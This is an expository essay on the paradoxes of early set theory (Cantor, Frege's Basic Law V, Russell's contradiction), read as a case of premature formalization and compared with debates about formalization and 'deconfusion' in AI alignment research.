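# Naive set theory's paradoxes as a case of premature formalization, and what they imply for AI alignment theory

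## Sets, formal systems and the charge of premature formalization

Russell's paradox is a contradiction that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell found in the theory of sets in 1901. A set is a collection that counts as a single object. Most familiar sets are not members of themselves. The set of all teacups, for example, is not a teacup. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is.

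The paradox did the most harm to the German logician Gottlob Frege. In 1893 he had published the first volume of a work meant to derive arithmetic from logic, and one of its axioms implied that Russell's set exists. Russell wrote to him about the paradox in June 1902, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, the second volume was already in press.

A mathematician who relies on an assumption only informally can easily escape such trouble. As the logician Hao Wang (1955) describes in *On Formalization*, the mathematician can conclude that an argument ending in a contradiction must be faulty, and never use it again. Wang thought that many working mathematicians could defend their indifference to the paradoxes in roughly this way. Frege could not, because a formal system breaks all reasoning into separate steps and permits each step wherever it occurs.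 Someone who has accepted "either a belongs to b or a does not belong to b" as an axiom cannot reject the same sentence when it appears in the derivation of a contradiction. Frege had to give up an axiom or a rule, along with every proof that used it.

One could call his mistake premature formalization, which means fixing an idea in exact axioms or definitions before anyone understands the idea, or the risk of relying on it, well enough. The same description might fit some work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers in that field who wrote formal models of agents reasoning about their successors also ran into problems with self-reference.

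### Sets, concepts and extensions

A set is determined entirely by its members. The set of primes below ten is {2, 3, 5, 7}, and the order of the list does not matter. The number 3 is a member of this set, written 3 ∈ {2, 3, 5, 7}. A subset of a set contains only members of that set, so {2, 3} is a subset of the primes below ten. However, {2, 3} is not a member of the set of primes below ten, because it is not one of the four numbers listed. The empty set has no members.

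A set is an object, so it can be a member of a set. For example, {{2, 3}, {5}} has two members, both of them sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* (2007) identifies this point as what older logicians' talk of classes had lacked. Russell distinguished the class as many, which is just the various things in it, from the class as one, which is a further thing. His question about self-membership makes sense only for the class as one.

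Frege worked with concepts and their extensions. A concept, for him, is what a predicate such as "is a mammal" stands for, and each object either falls under it or does not. The extension of a concept is the collection of exactly the things that fall under it, taken as one object. Different concepts can share an extension. "Is an even prime" and "is a whole number between 1 and 3" differ in meaning, but the number 2 and nothing else falls under each of them. Frege's axiom about extensions, Basic Law V, covers such cases. If εF stands for the extension of the concept F, then:

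εF = εG if and only if, for every x, F(x) if and only if G(x).

Under Basic Law V, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. In Frege's system, where every concept has an extension, this seemingly harmless rule for telling extensions apart implies a much stronger principle, unrestricted comprehension, on which every condition determines a set of exactly the things that meet it. Formally, for any condition φ, there is a set y such that, for every x, x ∈ y if and only if φ(x). The condition "x is prime" gives the set of primes, "x is not identical with x" gives the empty set because nothing meets it, and "x is not a member of x" gives the set that Russell asked about. Frege never listed unrestricted comprehension among his axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but he was committed to it because it follows from Basic Law V.

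"Naive set theory" here means any theory of sets that accepts unrestricted comprehension. The name is often misapplied to the work of Georg Cantor, the German mathematician who founded the theory of infinite sets. Cantor gave no formal system, and in a letter of 1899 he objected to the "naïve assumption" that every well-defined collection is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the paradoxes were contradictions only for people who accepted unrestricted comprehension.

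### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a fixed language and stated axioms and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight into its subject, because a clerk or a machine can do it by comparing the shapes of the signs with those the axioms and rules allow.

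In one very small formal system, for example, every sentence has the form "n is even" or "n is not even", with a numeral in place of n. The system has two axioms, "0 is even" and "1 is not even", and its only rules let one add 2 to the number in any sentence already in the proof. The sequence "0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even" is a proof that 4 is even.

A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths about its intended subject. The small system is both. Replacing its axioms with "0 is not even" and "1 is even" makes every theorem false of the whole numbers, so the system is no longer sound, but it is still consistent because it never proves a sentence together with its denial. Adding "1 is even" to the two original axioms instead makes the system inconsistent, since it already contained "1 is not even", but a clerk who checks its proofs will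 still find every step in order.

In a system with the ordinary rules of logic, a single contradiction makes every sentence provable. If P and not-P are both theorems, then "P or Q" follows from P for any sentence Q, and Q follows from "P or Q" and not-P. We can therefore prove both 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 in such a system, and we learn nothing from either proof. A sound system must be consistent, since a sentence and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound, as the swapped axioms show.

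Mechanical checking thus verifies the steps of a proof but gives no assurance about the axioms. Wang had this gap in mind when he described the foundations that Lagrange, Cauchy and Weierstrass gave the calculus as rigorous "though not necessarily reliable".

### Deconfusion and the example of infinity

Some alignment researchers also admire the history of set theory. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked for years on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, published an account of its research, compiled from several people's drafts and signed by Nate Soares. Soares called the aim of the work "deconfusion", by which he meant, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

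Soares's main example of deconfusion is infinity. He writes that when he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, though he was a lesser mathematician than they or Cantor were, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. On his account, people can pass deconfusion on to others.

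Soares does not spell out the answer to his childhood puzzle, but modern set theory supplies one. It compares the sizes of collections by pairing off their members. If someone puts eight new items in front of the endless list 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new items can take the numbers 0 to 7 and every old entry can move up by eight. The longer list pairs off exactly with the original, so the two have the same size. Removing infinitely many numbers from the list, however, can leave nothing (by removing them all), eight numbers (by removing everything from 8 upwards) or infinitely many (by removing the even ones). "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, so subtracting infinity from both sides cannot show that 8 equals 0.

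Soares then gives examples of successful formalization. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed that understanding in a few lines of mathematics that others could use. A footnote lists more successes, including Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis and "the development of formal foundations of mathematics".

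That last item includes Frege. He is essential to the history of the formal foundations of mathematics, yet every sentence is provable in his system. A reader can take this history as a model, in which exact concepts replaced confused ones and a science was built on them, or as a warning, in which the most exact statement of an idea was also the one that proved inconsistent. The infinity example does not decide between these readings, because Cantor clarified the arithmetic of the infinite without a formal system.

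Alignment researchers have argued over how closely deconfusion and formalization go together. Adam Shimi (adamShimi 2021) wrote in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization", and complained that MIRI's example had led newcomers to believe they needed advanced mathematics to contribute. Rob Bensinger, defending MIRI, replied that its work had always been about deconfusion, though MIRI had explained this badly. As he remembered it, the researchers tried to sketch how one might align a very capable AI and immediately ran into problems with self-reference. In his account, they discovered their confusion by trying to write the idea down, whereas Shimi worries about people who have written something down and believe they are no longer confused.

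### What "premature" might mean

"Formal" has several meanings. *How Notations Evolve* (2026) lists dictionary senses ranging from "precise, explicit, and unambiguous" to rigid and strict, even excessively so. Frege's system was formal in the narrow sense that anyone could check its proofs mechanically. People who complain about formality are often objecting to rigidity as well.

Someone who calls a formalization premature may mean that the axioms came before the concept was clear, that people trusted the axioms before testing them, or that people built other work on them too soon. These complaints are easy to confuse, and the division between them is only a working one, but each calls for different evidence.

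Software designers who warn against premature formalization usually worry that the concepts are unclear. *Tenfold*, a retrospective by the research lab Ink & Switch, uses "premature formality" for programs that make users declare a structure while an idea is still vague. Users may have no structure to declare, or one that rests on false assumptions, so they have to enter something bogus. The lab prefers to let people start with loose notes and add structure as they go. Shipman and Marshall's *Formality Considered Harmful* had earlier traced several unexpected difficulties with interactive systems to users being unwilling or unable to make their content and procedures explicit. These users rejected or worked around systems that required it.

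Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* describes a version of the problem that afflicts mathematicians, which he calls "obsessive formalization". A researcher rushes to an ad hoc definition, feels relieved to be back in mathematics, and from then on studies the definition without checking that it fits the idea. Shimi gives one of his own definitions of goal-directedness (the degree to which a system is pursuing a goal) as an example. One commenter suggested working through at least three different uses of a concept before settling on a definition. Shimi advises researchers from philosophy and most of the social sciences, however, to build more mathematical models than they are used to.

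This complaint against Frege would be that nobody in 1893 had a clear enough notion of an extension. That is hard to prove, since the notion did not seem unclear at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the link between concepts and classes as deeply ingrained in the minds of nineteenth-century logicians. People also disagree about what axioms are for. Schlimm's *Axioms in Mathematical Practice* (2013) describes an orthodox picture in which axioms come last and put order into an existing field, and it cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl's remark that the substance must be there before anyone can "generalize, formalize and axiomatize". Anyone who holds that view will find early axioms suspect. But Wang gives cases in which the exact definition had to come first. Mathematicians could not ask whether a continuous curve can fill a square until they had defined "continuous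 curve", and they needed formal notions of completeness and decidability before they could show that arithmetic lacks both. If Wang is right, some concepts become clear only because somebody formalized them while they were still obscure.

The complaint about trust is different, because a person can have a clear concept and a bad axiom. DevelopSense's *Premature Formalization* (2022), a post on software testing inspired by the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark about "premature optimization", makes a similar complaint. It defines a formal test as operating a product in specific ways to get specific evidence for a claim about its quality, and warns that testers who are too formal most of the time will miss bugs. This is probably because a fixed check catches the kinds of fault its author had thought of. Frege could likewise have checked any number of ordinary concepts, such as "is prime",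 without finding a problem.

Wang adds a reason for distrusting exact theories in general. Their terms are technical, so critics must first learn a new language, and a defender can almost always answer that critics have misunderstood the theory. The worst that happens to such a theory, he says, is "not refutation but neglect". Russell could nevertheless refute Frege's system in one letter, because a critic can demonstrate an inconsistency using only the system's own axioms and rules. Had Basic Law V been false but consistent, like the swapped axioms about even numbers, Russell could have shown that it was false only by comparing its theorems with some independent knowledge of extensions. Showing that a formal system is free of contradictions therefore does not show that it is true.

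Formalizing too early can be a mistake even when the axioms are sound. When the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched his axioms for probability, he declined to work out their logic in detail because, as Wang quotes him, it would be like calculating "to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Wang adds that the extra digits take time to calculate, make the result harder to use, and invite pointless questions about patterns in meaningless digits. If the axioms turn out to be false, the damage depends on how much has been built on them. Frege wrote in 1903 that he could not see how to give arithmetic a scientific foundation without extensions, and the paradox also threatened Russell's own project, which relied on the same principle. Mathematicians went on calculating as before, because they had never derived ordinary arithmetic from Basic Law V.

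## Cantor's infinite sets and the collections he excluded, 1874–1899

Cantor's theory of infinite sets began with comparing the sizes of sets by pairing off their members. Two sets have the same size if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them, meaning a pairing that gives each member of either set exactly one partner in the other. The even numbers and the natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) have the same size because 2 can be paired with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3, and so on. Cantor knew that this sounded wrong. In a passage translated in The Logic Museum's *Cantor's Philosophical Writing*, he grants that the set of all the numbers is "richer" than the set of even ones, since it also contains the odd ones, but insists that both have the same cardinal number, which measures size only by pairing.

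Cardinal numbers would be of little use if every infinite set could be paired off with every other. In November 1873 Cantor asked the German mathematician Richard Dedekind whether the natural numbers can be paired off with the real numbers, the points on a continuous line. Dedekind replied with a proof that they can be paired off with a smaller collection, the algebraic numbers. These are the solutions of equations with whole-number coefficients, such as √2, which solves x² − 2 = 0. MacTutor's *A history of set theory* describes the method that appeared in print. Each equation has an index, the sum of its degree and the sizes of its coefficients, so x² − 2 = 0 has index 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Only finitely many equations share an index, and each has finitely many solutions. Listing the solutions for index 2, then those for index 3, and so on therefore includes every algebraic number.

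A few days later Cantor proved that no list contains every real number. In a simplified version of his argument, we start with any list of real numbers and pick an interval, endpoints included, that leaves out the first number. Inside that interval we pick a smaller one that leaves out the second number, then a still smaller one that leaves out the third, and so on. Because the real line has no gaps, at least one point lies in all of these intervals, and that point is not on the list. Cantor published both results in 1874. Together they imply that some real numbers are not algebraic, since a list can contain all the algebraic numbers but not all the real ones.

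### The ordinal numbers of 1883

Cantor next extended counting past the finite numbers. In an 1883 monograph, usually called the *Grundlagen*, he introduced the ordinal numbers, which mark positions in an order. He generated them by two principles. Under the successor principle, every number has a next number. Under the limit principle, if a definite succession of numbers has no greatest member, there is a new number that comes next after all of them.

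The successor principle produces 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The limit principle then supplies ω, the first number after all the finite ones. The successor principle continues with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and the limit principle supplies ω·2 after those. By alternating the two principles, Cantor reached ω², ω to the power ω, and much larger numbers.

These numbers describe well-ordered sets, which are arranged so that every non-empty subset has a first member. The natural numbers in their usual order have the ordinal ω. Moving 1 to the end gives 2, 3, 4, …, 1, which has the ordinal ω + 1 because one item now comes after infinitely many others. The set has the same members, so its cardinal number is unchanged. Rearranging a finite set never changes its ordinal, so people who count only finite things have no reason to separate size from position. Cantor thought this was the essential difference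 between the finite and the infinite.

He also used the ordinals to build a scale of infinite sizes. His second number class contains all the ordinals with as many predecessors as there are natural numbers. He proved that this class is larger than the set of natural numbers and that no size lies between the two. The third class is larger still, and so on. He later called these sizes alephs and wrote them as ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ….

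The ordinals have no greatest member, so the limit principle would lead to a contradiction if all of them formed a definite succession, because it would then yield an ordinal greater than every ordinal. In *Cantor's Grundlagen*, the set theorist Donald A. Martin (2019) takes "definite succession" to mean a set. Cantor did not count the ordinals as a set, so on this reading the principle does not apply to all of them at once. But the principle then depends on what "set" means, and any unclarity in that word makes the principle unclear too.

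Martin thinks Cantor was not content with the phrase and looked for an exact condition for when the limit principle applies. Cantor added a restriction that allows a new number only if all the earlier numbers together have the size of a number class that already exists in full. This is too strict, because it rules out numbers he wanted to keep. Cantor held that another class follows the first, the second, the third and all the other finitely numbered classes. But the numbers in all these classes together outnumber those in any single one, so his restriction forbids the number that would begin the new class. Martin suggests a weaker condition that would allow it.

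### Cantor's theorem and the diagonal argument

In 1891 Cantor found a simpler proof that some infinite sets are larger than others, and it applies to any set. In its modern form, Cantor's theorem is that no set can be matched with its power set, the set of all its subsets, because the power set is always larger. Cantor himself spoke of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each member of a set. This is equivalent, since each function determines which members a subset includes.

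A small case shows how the proof works. The set {1, 2, 3} has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. Suppose someone assigns the subset {1, 2} to 1, the subset {3} to 2, and the empty set to 3. We can call the assignment f and tabulate what each subset contains:

| | Contains 1? | Contains 2? | Contains 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(1) = {1, 2} | **yes** | yes | no |
| f(2) = {3} | no | **no** | yes |
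| f(3) = {} | no | no | **no** |

The diagonal, in bold, reads yes, no, no. Changing each entry to its opposite gives no, yes, yes, which describes the subset {2, 3}. None of the three assigned subsets equals {2, 3}, because f(1) contains 1, which {2, 3} does not, while f(2) lacks 2 and f(3) lacks 3.

Nobody needs this argument to see that three numbers cannot cover eight subsets. Its advantage is that it involves no counting, so it works for infinite sets too. Let S be any set, and let f assign a subset f(x) to each member x. Define

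D = {x ∈ S : x ∉ f(x)},

the set of members of S that do not belong to their own assigned subsets. Suppose that D is itself assigned to some member d, so that f(d) = D. By the definition of D, d belongs to D if and only if d does not belong to f(d). But f(d) is D, so d belongs to D if and only if it does not. That is impossible, so f assigns D to nothing. Since f was any assignment at all, every assignment misses some subset. The power set is also at least as large as S, because each x pairs with the subset {x}, so it must be strictly larger.

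This kind of proof, called a diagonal argument, constructs an item that differs from every item on a list by reversing the first entry of the first item, the second entry of the second, and so on. Constructing D does not require unrestricted comprehension, because all its members come from a set we already have. The theorem also applies to power sets themselves. The power set of the natural numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers, the power set of that power set is larger still, and there is no largest set.

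### A set of everything and a set of all ordinals

If there is no largest set, there should be no set of everything. Suppose V is the set of all sets. Every subset of V is a set, so it is a member of V. The power set of V is therefore a subset of V and cannot be larger than V, but Cantor's theorem requires it to be larger. According to nLab's *Cantor's Paradox*, Cantor considered this argument before Russell did but never thought it a paradox. Russell, who did believe in a universal set, found his own contradiction by studying Cantor's proof.

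The ordinals lead to a similar result. If we count from 0, each ordinal gives the length of the series of ordinals before it. For example, 3 comes after 0, 1 and 2, and ω comes after all the finite numbers. Suppose all the ordinals form a set. They are well-ordered, so the set has an ordinal, δ, which is greater than every member. But δ is an ordinal, so it is one of the members, and is therefore greater than itself.

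People call this the Burali-Forti paradox, after Cesare Burali-Forti, who published a version of it in 1897. He did not think he had found a paradox. A contradiction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Burali-Forti rejected the assumption that if two transfinite order types differ, one must be larger (Criste, 2016, *Paradoxes of Early Set Theory*).

Burali-Forti had also misread Cantor's definition of a well-ordered set, as he acknowledged in a note eight months later. Every well-ordered class was "perfectly ordered" in the sense he had used, but the converse fails. The difficulty remained after the correction, because the argument also works with Cantor's definition. In the same year Cantor proved that any two ordinals are comparable, which ruled out Burali-Forti's conclusion for the ordinals themselves. That left the assumption that all the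 ordinals form a set open to question, and Cantor was already prepared to give it up.

### Consistent and inconsistent multiplicities

Cantor explained his position in letters, the earliest surviving of which, according to Criste, went to the mathematician David Hilbert in September 1897. A week later, he told Hilbert in another letter that the alephs cannot form a "finished" set, meaning one whose elements can be thought of, without contradiction, as all existing together. He called this result "the most important and noblest theorem of set theory".

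In August 1899 Cantor gave Dedekind a fuller account. He called any definite plurality of things a multiplicity. A multiplicity is inconsistent if assuming that all its elements "are together" leads to a contradiction, and consistent, or a set, if they can be together without contradiction. "Consistent" here describes a collection of things, not a formal system. Cantor's first example of an inconsistent multiplicity was the totality of everything thinkable, and he then used the argument about δ to prove that the ordinals form another.

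Cantor then used the inconsistent multiplicities in a proof of his long-held belief that every set can be well-ordered, which would mean that every infinite set has an aleph as its size. He supposed that some infinite multiplicity V has no aleph. One could pick an element of V for the ordinal 1, another for 2, and keep going. If the elements ever ran out, they would pair off with the ordinals used so far, and V would have an aleph after all. So they never run out, and V contains a copy of the entire series of ordinals, which makes it inconsistent and therefore not a set.

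Martin describes this as basically the standard modern proof. But the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who later edited Cantor's works, objected that Cantor had not shown that the ordinals fit inside V, that picking elements one after another relies on an intuition of time, and that Cantor drew conclusions about sets from multiplicities he himself considered contradictory. Criste defends Cantor against the objection about time, since Cantor often rejected temporal ideas of the infinite. Zermelo's last objection is harder to answer, because Cantor had given no rules for reasoning about a collection that cannot exist as one thing.

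Dedekind replied that he had read the letter many times but was "utterly unclear" about the distinction, and did not know what Cantor meant by the elements of a multiplicity existing together.

### Was Cantor ever naive?

The case for calling Cantor naive rests mainly on his 1895 definition of a set as "any collection into a whole" of definite and separate objects of our intuition or thought. The ordinals seem to be definite and separate objects of thought, so a reader could easily take this as unrestricted comprehension. Cantor told Hilbert in 1897 that he had meant something narrower. His word for "collection" was *Zusammenfassung*, an "assembling together", and he held that things can be assembled only if they can exist together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise interprets the definition as opposed to the naive view. However, few readers of the published paper can have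 known of Cantor's explanation.

Earlier evidence appears in the third paper of the series that includes the *Grundlagen*. In *Cantor and "absolute infinity"*, part of a mailing-list debate with the logician Arnon Avron, the philosopher William Tait (2006) pointed out that Cantor had already stated a principle of comprehension in that paper. Under this principle, a well-defined property picks out a set only within a given "conceptual sphere", and Cantor named arithmetic, function theory and geometry as such spheres. In the *Grundlagen* he added the condition that one can think of the collection as one thing, and he stated in an endnote that the transfinite numbers do not form a set.

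Avron complained that Cantor used comprehension whenever it suited him and never gave definite conditions for when it applies. Tait replied that he uses the rule that every real number has a multiplicative inverse only when it suits him, and that nobody thinks he is confused for excluding zero. The comparison helps defend Cantor against the charge of naivety, but Tait had only one known exception to exclude, while Cantor could not give a complete list of the exceptions to comprehension.

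Criste notes that people still commonly call Cantor's set theory naive, but she thinks they are wrong, and some historians agree. José Ferreirós finds the naive standpoint explicitly in Frege and Russell and implicitly in Dedekind, but not in Cantor. Michael Hallett emphasizes the idea behind the letters of 1899, that a collection fails to be a set exactly when part of it can be paired one-to-one with all the ordinals. In the abstract of *Cantor's Grundlagen and the Paradoxes of Set Theory*, Tait reports some agreement that Cantor's 1883 understanding of the transfinite numbers contained no implicit contradiction, but less agreement about why.

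Historians also disagree about when Cantor realized that the ordinals cannot form a set. Walter Purkert and Tait think he knew by 1883. Gregory Moore and Ferreirós date his concrete arguments to about 1896, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites good evidence for the later date. In the 1890s Cantor still wrote in print that all the alephs greater than a given one form "a set", which he would hardly have done if he had fully understood the problem. Both sides may be partly right. Cantor associated the whole series of ordinals with the Absolute, the infinity of God, which he thought mathematics could not determine. He could have excluded the series for that reason years before he knew of a contradiction. Tait admits that the endnote gives no argument in the case of the ordinals.

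Tait goes further and claims that Cantor explicitly warned Frege about extensions in a review of 1885. The review says that the extension of a concept is in general "quantitatively completely indeterminate". But Ebert and Rossberg, in *Cantor on Frege's Foundations of Arithmetic*, read this as a complaint about circularity. Cantor thought that measuring an extension requires the concept of number, so one cannot use extensions to define number. That complaint makes sense only if extensions are otherwise legitimate. Cantor also mentioned finite extensions alongside infinite ones, so "indeterminate" probably did not mean "too big to be a set". On this reading, which fits the text better, the review contained no such warning.

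### The missing test

Even if Cantor was never naive, he had no way to tell in advance which multiplicities are consistent. Criste reports that Shaughan Lavine traces this difficulty to the diagonal argument of 1891. Until then, Cantor's sets were the ones that could be counted off by ordinals. Power sets gave him another way to make sets, but he could not say where they belonged in the series of alephs. From then on, he could show that a multiplicity was not a set only by deriving a contradiction from it.

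This was a problem even for the real numbers, with which Cantor's theory had begun in 1874. In October 1898 he assured Hilbert that all the subsets of a finished set themselves form a finished set, because they are "together" in the original one, and that the real numbers are therefore a finished set. By May 1899 he was expressing doubts.

In a letter to Dedekind of August 1899, Cantor asked how he could know that the multiplicities to which he assigned alephs were not already inconsistent, with a contradiction that nobody had noticed yet. He answered that the same question arises for finite multiplicities, whose consistency is a "simple, unprovable truth". He called this truth the axiom of finite arithmetic, and took the consistency of the alephs as the corresponding axiom of transfinite arithmetic. Cantor was candid about the lack of proof, but hardly anyone doubts that three things can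 exist together, while he himself had just been unsure about the real numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Cantor's distinction between sets and inconsistent multiplicities "simply a verbal answer to the problem", because it lacked explicit criteria. Tait concedes that the criterion was only negative, and says that the modern search for new axioms aims to replace it with positive ones. Because the distinction was vague, nobody could have refuted Cantor in a letter, as Russell refuted Frege. Cantor could have taken any contradiction about a supposed set as proof that the multiplicity was inconsistent. For the same reason, anyone building on his theory could not check beforehand whether a new set would lead to a contradiction.

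Few people had the chance to study the collections Cantor excluded. He prepared a third part of his last major work, whose first two parts appeared in 1895 and 1897, to deal with the paradoxes and with well-ordering, but he had doubts about it and never published it. His endnote of 1883 was in print but easy to overlook. Purkert has suggested that Cantor put the remark there on purpose, so that readers would accept the theory before they met this complication. Tait hopes that this is false. He notes that Frege evidently read the monograph's account of the transfinite numbers, and speculates that a more prominent remark might have spared Frege some pain.

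## Frege's axioms and Russell's contradiction, 1893–1903

Cantor excluded some collections from his theory but could not say in advance which ones. Frege's theory of extensions had no exceptions, and he stated it exactly because he wanted to prove that arithmetic is part of logic, a view called logicism. A proof with gaps could not have shown this, because a step skipped as obvious may depend on something outside logic, such as a mental picture of points on a line.

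Frege worked towards the proof in three books. The *Begriffsschrift* ("Concept Script") of 1879 presented his first formal logic, and *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* of 1884 explained informally how arithmetic might reduce to logic. *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* ("Basic Laws of Arithmetic"), published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903, was meant to carry out the reduction in a formal system. By logic Frege meant laws that are true of the world and hold for every subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023) contrasts this with the modern conception, in which logicians mainly study sentences and the relations between them.

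Frege took numbers to be objects, and in 1884 he defined them as extensions. Roughly, the number two is the extension that contains every pair, and three the extension that contains every trio. Schirn (2018), in *The Semantics of Value-Range Names and Frege’s Proof of Referentiality*, points out that Frege took extensions for granted in his 1884 book. In his later system, he had to introduce them properly.

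### The system of 1893

Frege divided everything into objects and functions. "The square of x" stands for a function that turns 3 into 9. A concept is a function whose value is always one of two special objects, the True and the False. "Is greater than 5" stands for a concept whose value is the True for 7 and the False for 3. A complete sentence therefore names a truth value, much as "2 + 2" names a number.

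The system has quantifiers, which are signs for "every" and "some", over both objects and functions. It can express "every prime above 2 is odd", which quantifies over objects, and "two things are identical if every concept that applies to one also applies to the other", which quantifies over concepts. Frege's rules also let one replace the letter F in a law already proved with any condition, such as "is odd and greater than 5". This amounts to assuming that every condition in the language determines a concept.

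These axioms are consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) points out, they would all be true if there were only one object and two concepts, one that applied to the object and one that did not.

The trouble began when Frege added a sign for extensions, written here as ε. Putting ε in front of the name of a concept F produces εF, which names an object. Since everything is identical with itself, "εF = εF" is provable, and it follows that something is identical with εF. Every concept therefore has an extension, although Frege never listed this among his axioms.

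For his other primitive function signs, Frege stated what value the function has for each argument. But for ε he gave only an informal version of Basic Law V, by which two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. He then stated the formal version as the fifth of six basic laws, with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls surprisingly little fanfare. The law also covered functions that are not concepts. A function's "value-range" pairs each argument with its value, so the value-range of "the square of x" pairs 2 with 4 and 3 with 9. Extensions are the value-ranges of concepts, and they are enough to produce the contradiction.

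Extensions also simplified the system. "Is greater than 5" is a first-level concept because it applies to objects, and "applies to exactly two things" is a second-level concept because it applies to first-level concepts. Frege could avoid adding ever higher levels by replacing a concept with its extension, which is an object. He relied on this constantly, and value-ranges appear explicitly in 25 of the work's 27 definitions.

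### From Basic Law V to unrestricted comprehension

Frege did not need a new primitive sign for membership, because he could define it using extensions:

x ∈ y if and only if, for some concept G, y = εG and G(x).

An object is a member of y if it falls under some concept whose extension is y. To get unrestricted comprehension, we have to show that the members of εF are exactly the things that fall under F.

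Suppose x falls under F. Then F is a concept that has extension εF and applies to x, so x is a member of εF by definition. This direction does not use Basic Law V.

Now suppose x is a member of εF. By definition, x falls under some concept G with the same extension as F. G might not be F, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee that x falls under F. But by Basic Law V, since εF = εG, the same things fall under both concepts, so x falls under F.

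Hence, in Frege's system, for any concept F there is an object y such that, for every x, x ∈ y if and only if F(x). Since every condition determines a concept, this is unrestricted comprehension, which implies that Russell's set exists.

### The contradiction, line by line

Frege later gave two derivations of the contradiction himself. One goes through membership and Russell's set, and the other needs no definition of membership. It uses a concept R, defined as follows:

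R(x) if and only if, for some concept F, x = εF and not F(x).

An object falls under R if it is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under. The extension of "is a teacup", for example, falls under R because it is not a teacup. Let r = εR be the extension of R.

1. Suppose that R(r).
2. By the definition of R, there is a concept F such that r = εF and not F(r).
3. Since r is also εR, it follows that εR = εF.
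4. By Basic Law V, the same things fall under R and F.
5. By line 2, r does not fall under F, so it does not fall under R either.
6. Supposing R(r) has led to its own denial, so not R(r).
7. R is therefore a concept whose extension is r and which r does not fall under.
8. By the definition of R, this is enough for R(r).

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The argument does not use the principle that r must either fall under R or not, so it also works in weaker logics that reject this principle.

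The same reasoning applies outside set theory. Suppose a barber who lives in a village shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. Then he shaves himself if and only if he does not, so no such barber exists. This is no problem, because we had no reason to think he existed. Frege could not conclude that r does not exist, because his logic proved that it does.

The derivation uses Basic Law V only at line 4, and only its left-to-right half, by which the same things fall under two concepts if the concepts have the same extension. Frege called this half Vb. He noted that the other half, under which concepts that apply to the same things have the same extension, does not seem problematic. It would be true even if every concept had the same object as its extension.

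### A shortage of objects

Vb implies that two concepts have different extensions if different things fall under them. If we count concepts that apply to the same things as one, each concept has its own object as its extension, so there must be at least as many objects as concepts.

Suppose there are only two objects, a and b. Then there are four concepts: one that applies to neither, one to a alone, one to b alone, and one to both. Their four extensions are all objects, so there must be at least four objects. But four objects give sixteen concepts, and sixteen objects give 65,536. By Cantor's theorem, there are always more concepts than objects, even if there are infinitely many objects. R is Cantor's diagonal construction applied to the assignment of extensions to concepts, since it picks out the extensions that do not fall under their own concepts.

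The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and logicians accept some version of this diagnosis, but that it is still somewhat controversial. One complication is that the counting argument assumes a concept for every possible selection of objects, while Frege's rules guarantee one only for every condition his language can express. Without Basic Law V, his logic can be true in a domain where the concepts do not outnumber the objects. The law still fails there, because the language can express R, and that concept alone produces the contradiction.

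Another proposed diagnosis is indefinite extensibility, associated with the philosopher Michael Dummett. The concept "ordinal number" is indefinitely extensible because any definite collection of ordinals leads to an ordinal outside it. Wright (2019), in *How did the serpent of inconsistency enter Frege's paradise?*, argues that a special "reflexive" kind of indefinite extensibility is a source of paradox, but that indefinite extensibility in itself is not.

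The contradiction also depends on being able to quantify over concepts. Hamkins (2023), in *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory*, proved that today's standard set theory can assign a set to each definable class so that Basic Law V holds. The result is a theorem scheme, with a separate theorem for each pair of definitions. Basic Law V can hold there without Russell's contradiction because the definition of R contains the phrase "for some concept F", and standard set theory has no quantifier over classes to express it.

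### The foreword and section 31

In the foreword of 1893, Frege identified the weak point in his system, writing that, as far as he could see, a dispute could arise only over Basic Law V. But he seems to have worried that others would not accept it as a law of logic, as he did. This worry would not have led anyone to look for a contradiction, because a principle can be true without belonging to logic.

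Frege came closer to the real problem in section 31 of the first volume, where he argued that every correctly formed expression in his system refers to exactly one thing. Sentences in his system are names of truth values, so each would be either true or false and never both. If the basic laws are all true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, the system is sound and therefore consistent.

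Frege argued by induction. He tried to show that the primitive expressions refer, and that any longer expression built from referring ones also refers. One way to build an expression is to insert a name into a gap, as when inserting "7" into "… is greater than 5" gives a complete sentence. Another is to remove a name and leave a gap. Removing "7" from "7 is odd and 7 is greater than 5" leaves a name for the concept of being odd and greater than 5.

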